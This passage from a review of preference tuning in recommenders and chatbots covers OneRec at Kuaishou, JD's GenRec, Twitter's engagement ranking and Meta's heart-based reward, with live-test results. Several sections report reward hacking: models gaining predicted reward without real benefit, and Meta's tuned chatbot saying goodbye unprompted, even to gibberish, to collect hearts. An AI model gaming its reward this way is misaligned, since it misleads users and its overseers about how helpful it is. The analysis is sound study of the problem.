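RecPO beat S-DPO by 5 to 11 points, whereas S-DPO beat DPO by 3 points at most. Some of RecPO's gain over S-DPO may come simply from having a margin. With Qwen 7B as the base model, SimPO, which has a fixed margin, also beat S-DPO on all five datasets, by as much as 8 points on BeerAdvocate. RecPO beat SimPO on all five, so varying the margin probably also helps.

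Zhu and colleagues provide separate evidence, from tests on a whole catalogue, that ratings help. On MovieLens, the version of Mult-DPO that uses star ratings raised the smaller model's NDCG@5 from 0.065 to 0.073, above BigRec's 0.066. However, users do not rate most of what they watch or buy, and hours spent on a game are a rougher guide than ratings to how much someone liked it.

### Comparisons with conventional recommenders

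A language model with billions of parameters is expensive to run, so it should at least beat a small network trained on item IDs. In Ouyang and colleagues' results, whether it does depends heavily on the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning alone did worse than the best conventional model on four of the five datasets. S-DPO beat the best conventional model on three datasets but trailed it by about 10 points on Steam and LastFM. RecPO beat it on all five, but by only about a point on Steam and LastFM, and did worse on both when the base model was Qwen.

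Books were the exception, where even the supervised language model far outperformed the conventional models. A language model can probably infer a great deal about a book from its title, which the conventional models do not use.

Other papers report much larger leads. On Steam, Hu and colleagues measured 0.695 for S-DPO and 0.401 for SASRec, but Ouyang and colleagues found SASRec ahead, with 0.459 to S-DPO's 0.359. The two groups prepared the data differently and used different base models. Ouyang and colleagues also trained with lists in which half the candidates were items the same user chose later, but tested with randomly chosen competing items. That mismatch may have lowered the language models' scores.

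There is some reason to doubt the conventional baselines in these papers. Hu and colleagues report figures for them on LastFM and Goodreads that are identical to those of Chen, Tan and colleagues, so they are not a second measurement. Chen, Tan and colleagues tuned the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, but used a single learning rate and batch size for all three models. SASRec came last or joint last of the three on every dataset, although Li and colleagues found it the strongest of the same three. A fair comparison would tune the conventional models as much as the new method and also train them with preference losses, since Li and colleagues found that DPO, S-DPO and SimPO all improved a conventional recommender too.

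### Using NDCG as the reward

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a recommender for the order of its list, as it does for search rerankers. *Rank-GRPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2025) did this for film requests on Reddit. The model reads a conversation instead of a viewing history and writes 20 titles with their release years. Films that got a positive response in the conversation count as correct.

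When ordinary GRPO uses the DCG of the whole list as the reward, a bad suggestion in tenth place gets credit for a good one in first place. Rank-GRPO calculates a separate reward for each position and compares it with the rewards at the same position in other lists for the same conversation. The table shows two versions of this reward for a list of four films, of which the first and third are relevant.

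| Position | Relevant | Ordinary GRPO | Rank-GRPO, DCG from here down | Rank-GRPO, this film only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The version that rewards each film only for itself worked best. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the conversation influences each choice far more than the earlier films in the list do. Early in training, relevant films appeared more often near the bottom of the list, but they later moved towards the top.

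Before reinforcement learning, the models learned from lists written by GPT-4o. The researchers matched these lists to the catalogue, had GPT-4o rate the candidates, and corrected the scores for GPT-4o's bias towards certain popular films. The next table gives NDCG@20 on the test conversations.

| Base model | Supervised | Ordinary GRPO | Rank-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.070 | 0.095 | 0.108 |
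| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.084 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

Rank-GRPO improved on the supervised models by 41 to 53 per cent, and ordinary GRPO achieved most of that gain. The tuned 3-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.119 without special training. Supervised training was important, especially for the smallest model, which reached only 0.043 when reinforcement learning started from the untuned version. These scores are not comparable with those for Mult-DPO on the same Reddit data, because the Mult-DPO test combined several users' recommendations into one set of right answers.

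*Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) trains a model to write search queries. Given a user's past purchases, the model describes what the user might buy next, and BM25 searches the catalogue using that description. The model is trained with GRPO, and the reward is the NDCG of the search results. Lin and colleagues chose this reward over a learned reward model partly to avoid reward hacking.

They started from Qwen 2.5 3B without supervised fine-tuning, so their gains are not comparable with Rank-GRPO's. The table shows NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, on Amazon beauty products. UniSRec is a conventional recommender that also uses product descriptions.

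| Method | Products seen in training | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model with BM25 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Rec-R1 with BM25 | 1.74 | 3.38 |
| UniSRec, better of two versions | 2.23 | 2.08 |

Rec-R1 more than doubled the untuned model's score but still trailed UniSRec on familiar products. Lin and colleagues point out that the link between past and future purchases is often too weak to reason about in words, whereas a conventional model can learn which products tend to follow each other from large numbers of purchase sequences. The language model did better on new products, which have no such sequences to learn from.

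## Recommending items: live tests on large platforms

In a live test, or A/B test, a platform gives a new recommender to a random share of its users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the existing system. Unlike a test on stored histories, a live test shows how people respond to items they have not seen before. Several Chinese platforms have tested preference-tuned recommenders this way, measuring watch time, clicks and sales.

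### Items as codes, rewards from logs

A recommender on a large platform usually outputs codes that stand for items, rather than words as a chat model does. Kuaishou, a short-video app with 400 million daily users, has billions of videos, too many for each to have its own token. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each video three codes instead. The system first represents each video as a list of numbers, based on its content and on users' behaviour. An algorithm then sorts all the videos into 8,192 clusters, and the number of a video's cluster is its first code. To get the second code, the algorithm subtracts the centre of the cluster from the video's list of numbers and clusters what remains. It repeats this step for the third. The first code therefore stands for a broad category and the others for finer distinctions.

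The recommender takes the codes of videos the user has watched and generates the codes of videos to show next. It works like a language model but doesn't have to be built from a pretrained one. Kuaishou trained OneRec on behaviour logs alone, whereas the shopping platform JD started from Qwen 2.5.

Kuaishou's reward model also differs from those for summaries. It predicts whether a user will watch a video, like it, follow its creator and so on. It learns from logs of what users did, with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each behaviour, so its training uses no comparisons or Bradley-Terry model. In the later version of OneRec, another network combines the information behind these predictions into a single score.

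Kuaishou's system keeps only RLHF's method of training a model to score outputs and tuning a policy to raise the score. The labellers of 2020 read two summaries and chose the better one by an agreed standard, whereas Kuaishou's users are only watching videos, and the company decides which behaviour counts as approval and how much. The company can also add its own aims. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the team reduced the reward for videos from content farms whenever their share exceeded a target, which cut their exposure by 9.59 per cent. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) warns that exposure bias in the logs can limit the gains from tuning and encourage reward hacking.

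### OneRec with DPO

The first version of OneRec wrote a list of five videos at a time. It learned from sessions that met certain criteria, such as the user watching at least five videos or liking or sharing some of them. A user sees only one list per request, so the logs contain no pairs of lists to compare. Deng and colleagues used the reward model to make pairs:

1. The current model generates 128 lists for a user.
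2. The reward model scores every list.
3. The highest-scoring list becomes the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output.
4. DPO tunes the model on this pair, with the current model as the reference model. Ordinary supervised training continues alongside.
5. The updated model generates the next lists.

Only 1 per cent of training examples went through these steps. Raising the share to 5 per cent took five times as much computation to generate the lists and brought little further improvement.

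In offline tests, tuning raised the best list's predicted chance of a like from 0.066 to 0.120. But the same reward model had chosen the training pairs and made the prediction, and Deng and colleagues say likes are a weakness of the system in live use. The offline figure was evidently a poor predictor of users' behaviour.

The live test covered 1 per cent of traffic on the app's main page. The table shows changes relative to the existing system, in which several models narrow the candidates in stages.

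| Version | Total watch time | Average time per video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters, supervised | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| 1 billion parameters, supervised | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| 1 billion parameters, with DPO | +1.68% | +6.56% |

Preference tuning added 0.47 points of watch time, a little less than the larger model did. Time per video rose much more than total time, so users probably watched 4 to 5 per cent fewer videos. The paper does not give the length of the test or margins of error.

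### OneRec with reinforcement learning

The later version generates single videos and replaces DPO with a variant of GRPO. For 1 per cent of users, the model generates a group of 512 videos and the reward model scores them. The team dropped the KL penalty because supervised training, which continues at the same time, keeps the model stable. The variant also limits updates that lower the probability of poor videos, since these updates can become very large.

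The team tested two versions for a week with 5 per cent of traffic, on the main app and a second app, Kuaishou Lite. One version used the tuned generator alone, and the other also used the reward model to choose among the generator's outputs. The table shows changes relative to the existing system.

| Measure | Kuaishou, generator alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, generator alone | Lite, with selection |
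|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

Kuaishou regards a 0.1 per cent change in stay time as statistically significant. By that standard, the generator alone did not significantly change stay time, and selection produced almost all of the gain.

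The baseline also inflates OneRec's gains. At busy times, Kuaishou's existing system answers some requests with leftover results from earlier ones, and OneRec replaced only this part of the service, which handles about a quarter of traffic. The team also tested the old system with fresh results for every request, on 1 per cent of traffic. Compared with that group, OneRec with selection raised stay time by only 0.20 per cent on the main app and 0.55 per cent on Lite, where likes fell by 1.71 per cent. More than half of the original gain in stay time therefore came from replacing stale results. Subtracting the benefit of fresh results suggests that the generator alone would have trailed the old system by about 0.3 points on the main app and 0.6 on Lite.

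### Tuning against selecting

The test does not directly compare tuning with selecting, because the team had tuned the generator in both versions. An earlier set of live tests comes closer to that comparison by varying how many candidates the model generated for each request, with and without reinforcement learning. The reward was the predicted chance that the user would view the video. The table shows the change in app stay time relative to the existing system.

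| Candidates | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning | Gain from tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.10% | +0.39% | 0.49 |
| 128 | +1.11% | +1.49% | 0.38 |
| 512 | +1.66% | +1.75% | 0.09 |

Without tuning, increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 512 added 1.76 points, far more than tuning added at any candidate count. Tuning makes good videos more likely to appear among the first few outputs, but a system that can choose from 512 candidates will probably find those videos without tuning. Tuning still reduces the computation needed, since the tuned model with 128 candidates came close to the untuned model with 512.

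These runs also reduced the number of videos viewed by about 4 to 16 per cent, so stay time alone overstates the benefit. With the combined score as the reward, reinforcement learning raised stay time by 0.26 per cent on the main app and 0.22 per cent on Lite, and views rose slightly too.

Selection has an advantage over tuning because the reward model can score each candidate when the request arrives, whereas tuning has to build the same knowledge into the generator's probabilities beforehand. Selection also takes less computation here than for summaries, because each candidate is only three codes long. But with selection, the best version of OneRec again uses one model to find candidates and another to rank them, although the team set out to replace such multi-stage systems with a single model.

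The results also showed signs of overoptimisation. When the team trained on outputs from the current policy instead of the original model, the predicted reward rose by 5.6 per cent, but stay time rose by only 0.04 points. The team attributes the difference to slight reward hacking.

*SWIM* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that a better evaluator can help even when the generator stays the same. The generator arranges 60 candidate videos into about 70 lists for Kuaishou's main feed, and the evaluator picks one list. Replacing only the evaluator raised stay time by 0.351 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.27 to 0.42 per cent) in a seven-day test on 5 per cent of traffic.

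A system can also apply the reward while the model generates the codes. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested this on data from Kuaishou's live-streaming service. Both this method and reinforcement learning shifted the candidates towards the platform's business goals.

### ReAlign: a reward model for whole lists

A generator may have less need of a selector when it only has to reorder a short list. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, use a reward model during training and leave it out when the system serves users. The reward model scores a whole list L for user u:

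$$r(u,L)=\sum_{t} p_t v_t,\qquad p_t=\prod_{j<t}(1-h_j)$$

Here v is the predicted value of the item at position t, p is the chance that the user reaches that position, and h is the chance that a user who reaches a position leaves there. Suppose item A is worth 1 and item B is worth 0.5. If A comes first and 40 per cent of users leave after it, the list scores 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. If B comes first and 60 per cent leave, the list scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9. The reward model learns v and h from logs. It predicts each kind of engagement separately, and the developers set the weights that combine them.

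The generator first learns to imitate lists that users were shown. The researchers then collect alternative lists for the same request from the logs, the generator itself and other rerankers. The reward model scores these lists, and the generator learns to match its probabilities to the scores, partly through the PRO loss for ranked lists.

On KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, the generator's NDCG was 0.831 after imitation and 0.855 after tuning. Using the reward model to pick from a fixed set of orders gave 0.852. Tuning did at least as well as selecting, unlike with OneRec. One likely reason is that ReAlign's generator sees every candidate before it writes the list, while OneRec's has to find videos in a catalogue of billions. The fixed set may also have left out the best orders. Yan and Li report no live test, so it is not yet known whether the result would hold for users' behaviour.

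*S-GRec* also keeps its language-model judge out of the live system. It was tested live on 5 per cent of advertising traffic in WeChat Channels, a Chinese video service, and reports gains in both revenue and user satisfaction.

### Replacing the reward model with users' responses

Once OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, the team could learn from how users responded to OneRec's recommendations. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based mainly on watch time. Longer videos tend to get more watch time, so the system compares each watch time with the same user's times on videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos in a training batch by this measure get an advantage of +1, videos the user marked "dislike" get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

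When the team trained only on user responses to the old system's recommendations, comments on the main app fell by 4.98 per cent relative to OneRec-V1, the earlier version with reinforcement learning. When they included responses to OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.39 per cent. Fresh comparisons had similarly helped the 2019 summariser.

The team then compared the new reward with the reward model in a live test. The table shows changes relative to OneRec-V1, but all three versions also have a new architecture, so only the differences between the columns reflect the reward.

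| Measure | Reward model | Users' responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay time, Kuaishou | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Stay time, Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |

The differences in stay time are too small to be significant by Kuaishou's own standard. Each method largely improved what it rewarded. The reward model did much better on likes and comments, which it was trained to predict, while the other reward was based mostly on watch time.

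For the main live test, the team nevertheless left out the reward model to keep the system simple. This version had more parameters and used longer histories. It raised stay time over OneRec-V1 by 0.467 per cent on the main app and 0.741 per cent on Lite in a week-long test on 5 per cent of traffic. In a separate test where it handled every request, views of new videos fell by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on Lite. The test did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the system, but such a fall could make it hard for new videos to get viewers.

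### Recommendations that do not exist

Three codes with 8,192 values each allow about 550 billion combinations, far more than the number of videos. A model can therefore output an invalid combination, one that matches no video. After reinforcement learning, more than half of OneRec's outputs were invalid.

The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the problem to negative advantages. When an update makes one output less probable, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most probable. Some valid codes end up with probabilities as low as those of invalid ones, so the model's probabilities no longer distinguish them.

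To fix this, the team picked five of every 128 outputs at random, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignored the invalid ones. The valid share rose to 95 per cent. When the team rewarded the five most probable outputs instead, the model learned to keep only its top outputs valid. Random selection also raised app stay time by 0.13 per cent, perhaps because the system had more real videos to choose from.

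Models can avoid invalid outputs. The model in *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) wrote only valid codes for advertisements on four public datasets, though all were far smaller than Kuaishou's catalogue. A prefix tree can rule out invalid codes, but this takes extra computation. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) used one in its offline tests, so every output was a real product. The reward could still be hacked.

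### GenRec's gated reward

In *GenRec*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned JD's recommender with GRPO and a reward model trained to predict users' preferences. They found that the policy could earn rewards by generating valid codes for irrelevant products, so they set the reward to 0 unless another score passed a threshold. They also gave products the user had clicked or bought the highest reward in their group, in case the reward model underrated them. The table gives an example.

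| Product | Predicted preference | Passes the gate | User clicked or bought | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | No | No | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |

The researchers call this a relevance gate but do not define the score it uses, so other developers could not reproduce it from the paper.

The next table gives offline results for a 3-billion-parameter model. The invalid rate is the share of generated codes that match no product.

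| Training | Hit rate@50 | Reward of the top output | Invalid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.719 | 0.103 | 4.96% |
| GRPO | 0.725 | 0.118 | 6.03% |
| GRPO with supervised loss | 0.744 | 0.121 | 2.68% |
| GRPO with supervised loss, no gate | 0.702 | 0.107 | 1.96% |

GRPO alone made invalid outputs more common, but continuing supervised training alongside it more than halved them. Without the gate, the model produced even fewer invalid codes and still had a higher reward than the supervised model, but it found the right product less often.

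In the live test, the supervised and tuned versions each had 10 per cent of traffic on JD's homepage feed for a month. The baseline was the existing system.

| Version | Clicks | Transactions | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +8.5% | +7.3% | 48.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | +9.5% | +8.7% | 57.3% |

Supervised training accounts for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added 1.0 point for clicks and 1.4 for transactions. Both versions significantly outperformed the existing system, but Zou and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not report whether the difference between the two versions was significant.

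The paper does not define the exposure rate either. It is probably the share of displayed products that GenRec had suggested, since GenRec supplies candidates to a later ranking model. If so, the rise may be partly because tuning led GenRec to suggest products that the ranking model scores highly. *HGenPush* (2026) deliberately aims for this kind of agreement in Kuaishou's push notifications. Adding a module that learns from users' viewing increased its gain in click-through rate over the existing system from 0.998 to 1.577 per cent.

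### When to trust the reward

Other work at JD suggests that a reward model helps with only some users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ordering 50 candidates generated by a recommender. The right product's average rank was 15.8 when the candidates were sorted by the recommender's own probability and 15.3 when they were sorted by the reward model's score, so the reward model hardly helped overall.

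In the 42 per cent of cases where the recommender had ranked the right product outside its top third, the reward model moved it up from 30th to 19th on average. Some improvement was to be expected because the researchers had selected cases where the recommender did badly, but a random order would have put the product at about 25th, so the reward model did add information. The averages also imply that it moved the right product down from about 5th to 13th in the remaining cases.

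Xu and colleagues therefore use GRPO only when the recommender ranks the right product low and the reward model clearly separates it from irrelevant ones. In all other cases, they use supervised training. In a live test, this raised effective page views by 0.43 per cent.

### Ranking what users bought, clicked and ignored

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, learns from several levels of user behaviour without a reward model. In *RankGR*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who buys a coat and a computer, clicks on a broom and ignores some chips. The loss raises the probability of each purchase relative to everything below it, then does the same for the clicked broom, and so on. This loss resembles S-DPO but has no reference model, so it acts directly on the probabilities that determine the ranking.

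This is closer to learning from comparisons than predicting watch time is, but some comparisons don't reflect the user's choice. The lowest level contains products that Taobao's ranking model selected but never showed the user. The recommender therefore learns that the user prefers the ignored chips to products they couldn't have seen, which builds exposure bias into the training data.

RankGR also adds a second stage that rescores the candidates. In offline tests on Taobao data, the preference loss alone raised the hit rate@20 for clicks from 9.5 to 11.0 per cent, the second stage alone raised it to 10.0 per cent, and the two together raised it to 12.3 per cent.

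The live test ran from 20 to 27 January on 5 per cent of traffic in Taobao's "Guess You Like" section. RankGR replaced a generative recommender that had neither addition. Page views rose by 1.08 per cent and transactions by 0.57 per cent. Fu and colleagues did not test the preference loss separately on users and give no margins of error.

*Align3GR* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 7B on both generated negatives and users' responses. The system first learned to prefer the user's real next item to items it had generated. The early negatives shared no codes with the right item, and later ones shared progressively more. The system then learned from feedback on its own recommendations, first comparing liked items with disliked ones, then liked items with ignored ones. In offline tests on musical instruments, 14.4 per cent of right items appeared in the top ten, compared with 13.0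 per cent for ordinary S-DPO.

Ye and colleagues, who work at Kuaishou, tested Align3GR for "multiple weeks" on 10 per cent of traffic, more than 40 million users, on an advertising platform they do not name. Revenue rose by 1.432 per cent over a conventional system that matches users to items by similarity. TIGER, an earlier generative recommender, gained 0.555 per cent over the same baseline. Preference tuning's share of the extra revenue is unknown, because Align3GR also differs from TIGER in its codes and supervised training, and the researchers did not run a live test without preference tuning.

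## Training on stated satisfaction instead of clicks

A reward model trained on clicks and watch time, like OneRec's, learns to predict what will hold a user's attention. But people can watch an argument to the end and still wish the app had not shown it. Economists distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which are what people choose, and *stated preferences*, which are what they say they want. Where the two differ, tuning a recommender to raise watch time may give people more of what they would rather not see.

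### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's (now X's) engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

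A preprint of the study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) gives the answers as percentages. The remaining answers were "indifferent".

| Tweets | Answer | Most recent first | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Wanted | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| All | Unwanted | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Political | Wanted | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Political | Unwanted | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Engagement ranking did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD) of users' average ratings, but worse on political tweets, by 0.18 SD. It also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

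The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility reduced it sharply, without showing users more tweets from their own side.

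This third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, and it used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of engagement matters. It compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values a language model labelled in posts. Users' values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. Their likes and reposts matched their values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to disagree.

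Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Part of the problem may therefore be which behaviour a platform rewards, which it could change without asking users anything. The evidence on replies is limited, though, because the study had only 961 engagement actions from 149 people, and fewer than 7 per cent of those actions were replies.

### The case against relying on surveys

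Economists often trust revealed preferences over stated ones, because people's answers may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. There is also strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They cite experiments from 2020 in which a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

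Stated answers can also conflict with deliberate choices. People choose which accounts to follow, but participants in the Twitter audit said they did not want 13 per cent of the recent tweets from accounts they followed. Asking about a single tweet cannot establish whether the follow or the answer is the better guide to what a person wants.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Platforms got very different answers when they asked whether people like a post than when they asked whether it is good for the world. Most people answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube used mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose the wording to get the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation.

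The most practical objection is that few users answer, so platforms must predict everyone else's answers. At one platform, predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing posts by such predictions raises average satisfaction by only a fifth as much as choosing by the real answers would. The benefit of Milli and colleagues' third feed would shrink accordingly.

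One advantage of surveys is that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users produces most likes and comments. However, users decide whether to answer, and a low response rate brings back much of the bias.

Short-term behaviour is also an unreliable measure of what keeps users. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The week-long tests common at video platforms would have led to the wrong choice in both cases.

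Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive" across the industry. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

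### Questionnaires on a video app

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a Kuaishou system that trains on answers to one question: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those users respond, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. It also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, which leaves out people who swiped away sooner.

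If the team simply mixed these answers with the behaviour data, they would have almost no effect on the ranking model. EASQ therefore gives them their own parameters:

1. The main network turns the features of a user and a video into a list of numbers. A small add-on, called a LoRA module, computes a correction to that list. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a LoRA module of rank 8 has 16,000 weights instead of a million, so it can learn from less data.
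2. A separate questionnaire network uses the corrected list to predict satisfaction. Training on the answers changes this network and the LoRA module but not the main network.
3. The main ranking model also uses the corrected list, but training on behaviour cannot change the LoRA module and so cannot overwrite what it learned from the answers.

The questionnaire network can score any video for any user, including the great majority who never answer, because it predicts from features they share with people who did. Its predictions will be poor for users whose tastes differ from those of respondents with similar features.

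The last step uses DPO to bring these preferences into the main ranking. Ordinary DPO compares the policy with a fixed reference model, which would soon be out of date in a system that learns continuously. EASQ uses the questionnaire network as the reference instead, and it keeps learning from new answers. With ŷ for the main model's scores and ŝ for the questionnaire network's, the loss for a satisfying video (+) and an unsatisfying one (−) is:

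$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat y_+}{\hat y_-}-\log\frac{\hat s_+}{\hat s_-}\right]\right)$$

This changes the role of the reference, which in ordinary DPO keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. EASQ instead uses the behaviour loss, a form of BPR trained alongside, for that purpose. The reference also has little effect on each update, because β is 0.1. Suppose the main model scores the two videos equally. If the questionnaire network scores the satisfying video twice as high as the other, the update has a weight of 0.52. If those scores are reversed, the weight is 0.48. For pairs like this, the loss is close to an ordinary pairwise loss on the questionnaire answers.

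The live test lasted seven days and covered 5.1 per cent of traffic in two parts of the app. The table shows changes relative to the existing system.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| App stay time | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
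| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |

Satisfaction and watch time both rose, and the gains in stay time were well above the 0.1 per cent that Kuaishou treats as significant. However, the same questionnaire supplied both the training data and the measure of satisfaction. The test also compared the whole system with one that had neither the questionnaire answers nor the extra networks, so DPO's share of the live gain is unknown. In offline tests, removing DPO made the ranking worse, but removing the LoRA module worsened it most.

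### Hearts on a chatbot's replies

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1 per cent of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs up because hearts were more strongly correlated with users returning in their second week, though this does not show that pleasing replies brought people back.

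The reward model is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests, so the score predicted that change well for models that had not been tuned to raise it.

The team then tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on predicted hearts.

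| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 19 to 37 per cent for the higher weight and 1 to 19 per cent for the lower one. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, although one user can send many. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater, and the smaller gain is doubtful.

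People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The tuned model learned to exploit this signal by saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered with a farewell each time. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The overoptimised summaries of 2020 had picked up their stock ending, a plea for help, in much the same way.

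Reply length barely changed, so the usual length bias does not explain this. Tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which resembles the relevance gate in JD's recommender.

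### Wishes put into words

A heart or a "dissatisfied" answer does not show what the user liked or disliked. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Meta that lets people type, speak or tap to ask for changes, such as fewer political videos or more cooking. A language model keeps a written profile of these wishes, and another model, with 8 billion parameters, scores candidate posts against it. The system removes posts that conflict with the profile and ranks the rest by a weighted average of this score and predicted engagement.

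The scoring model was first trained by supervised fine-tuning on labels from a group of larger language models, which agreed with people 96 per cent of the time. It was then trained with DPO on pairs derived from users' actions, such as tapping "Show Less", and from further judgements by the language models. The table gives percentages for deciding whether a post matches a user's profile. Precision is the share of posts marked as matches that really match, recall is the share of real matches that the model finds, and F1 combines the two.

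| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 83.84 | 47.06 | 60.22 | 53.00 |
| Supervised | 98.21 | 78.20 | 74.86 | 76.97 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 98.85 | 79.16 | 79.41 | 79.51 |

Supervised tuning added 24 points of F1 and DPO added 2.5, mostly by finding more of the matching posts. Even that small DPO gain is uncertain, because DPO used new data as well as a new loss, and the test labels came from the same language models as the supervised training labels. The figures are also inconsistent. They imply that matching posts made up about 15 per cent of the test set in the first row, 4 per cent in the second and 3 per cent in the third, although all three rows should describe the same posts.

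A separate test used 1,029 examples labelled by people. The final model had an F1 of 75.1, compared with 39.1 for the untuned model, so training helped a great deal. The paper gives no result on this test for supervised tuning alone. Judging from the recall figures, only 87 of the examples were matches, so a gain in recall as large as DPO's would mean finding about four more matching posts.

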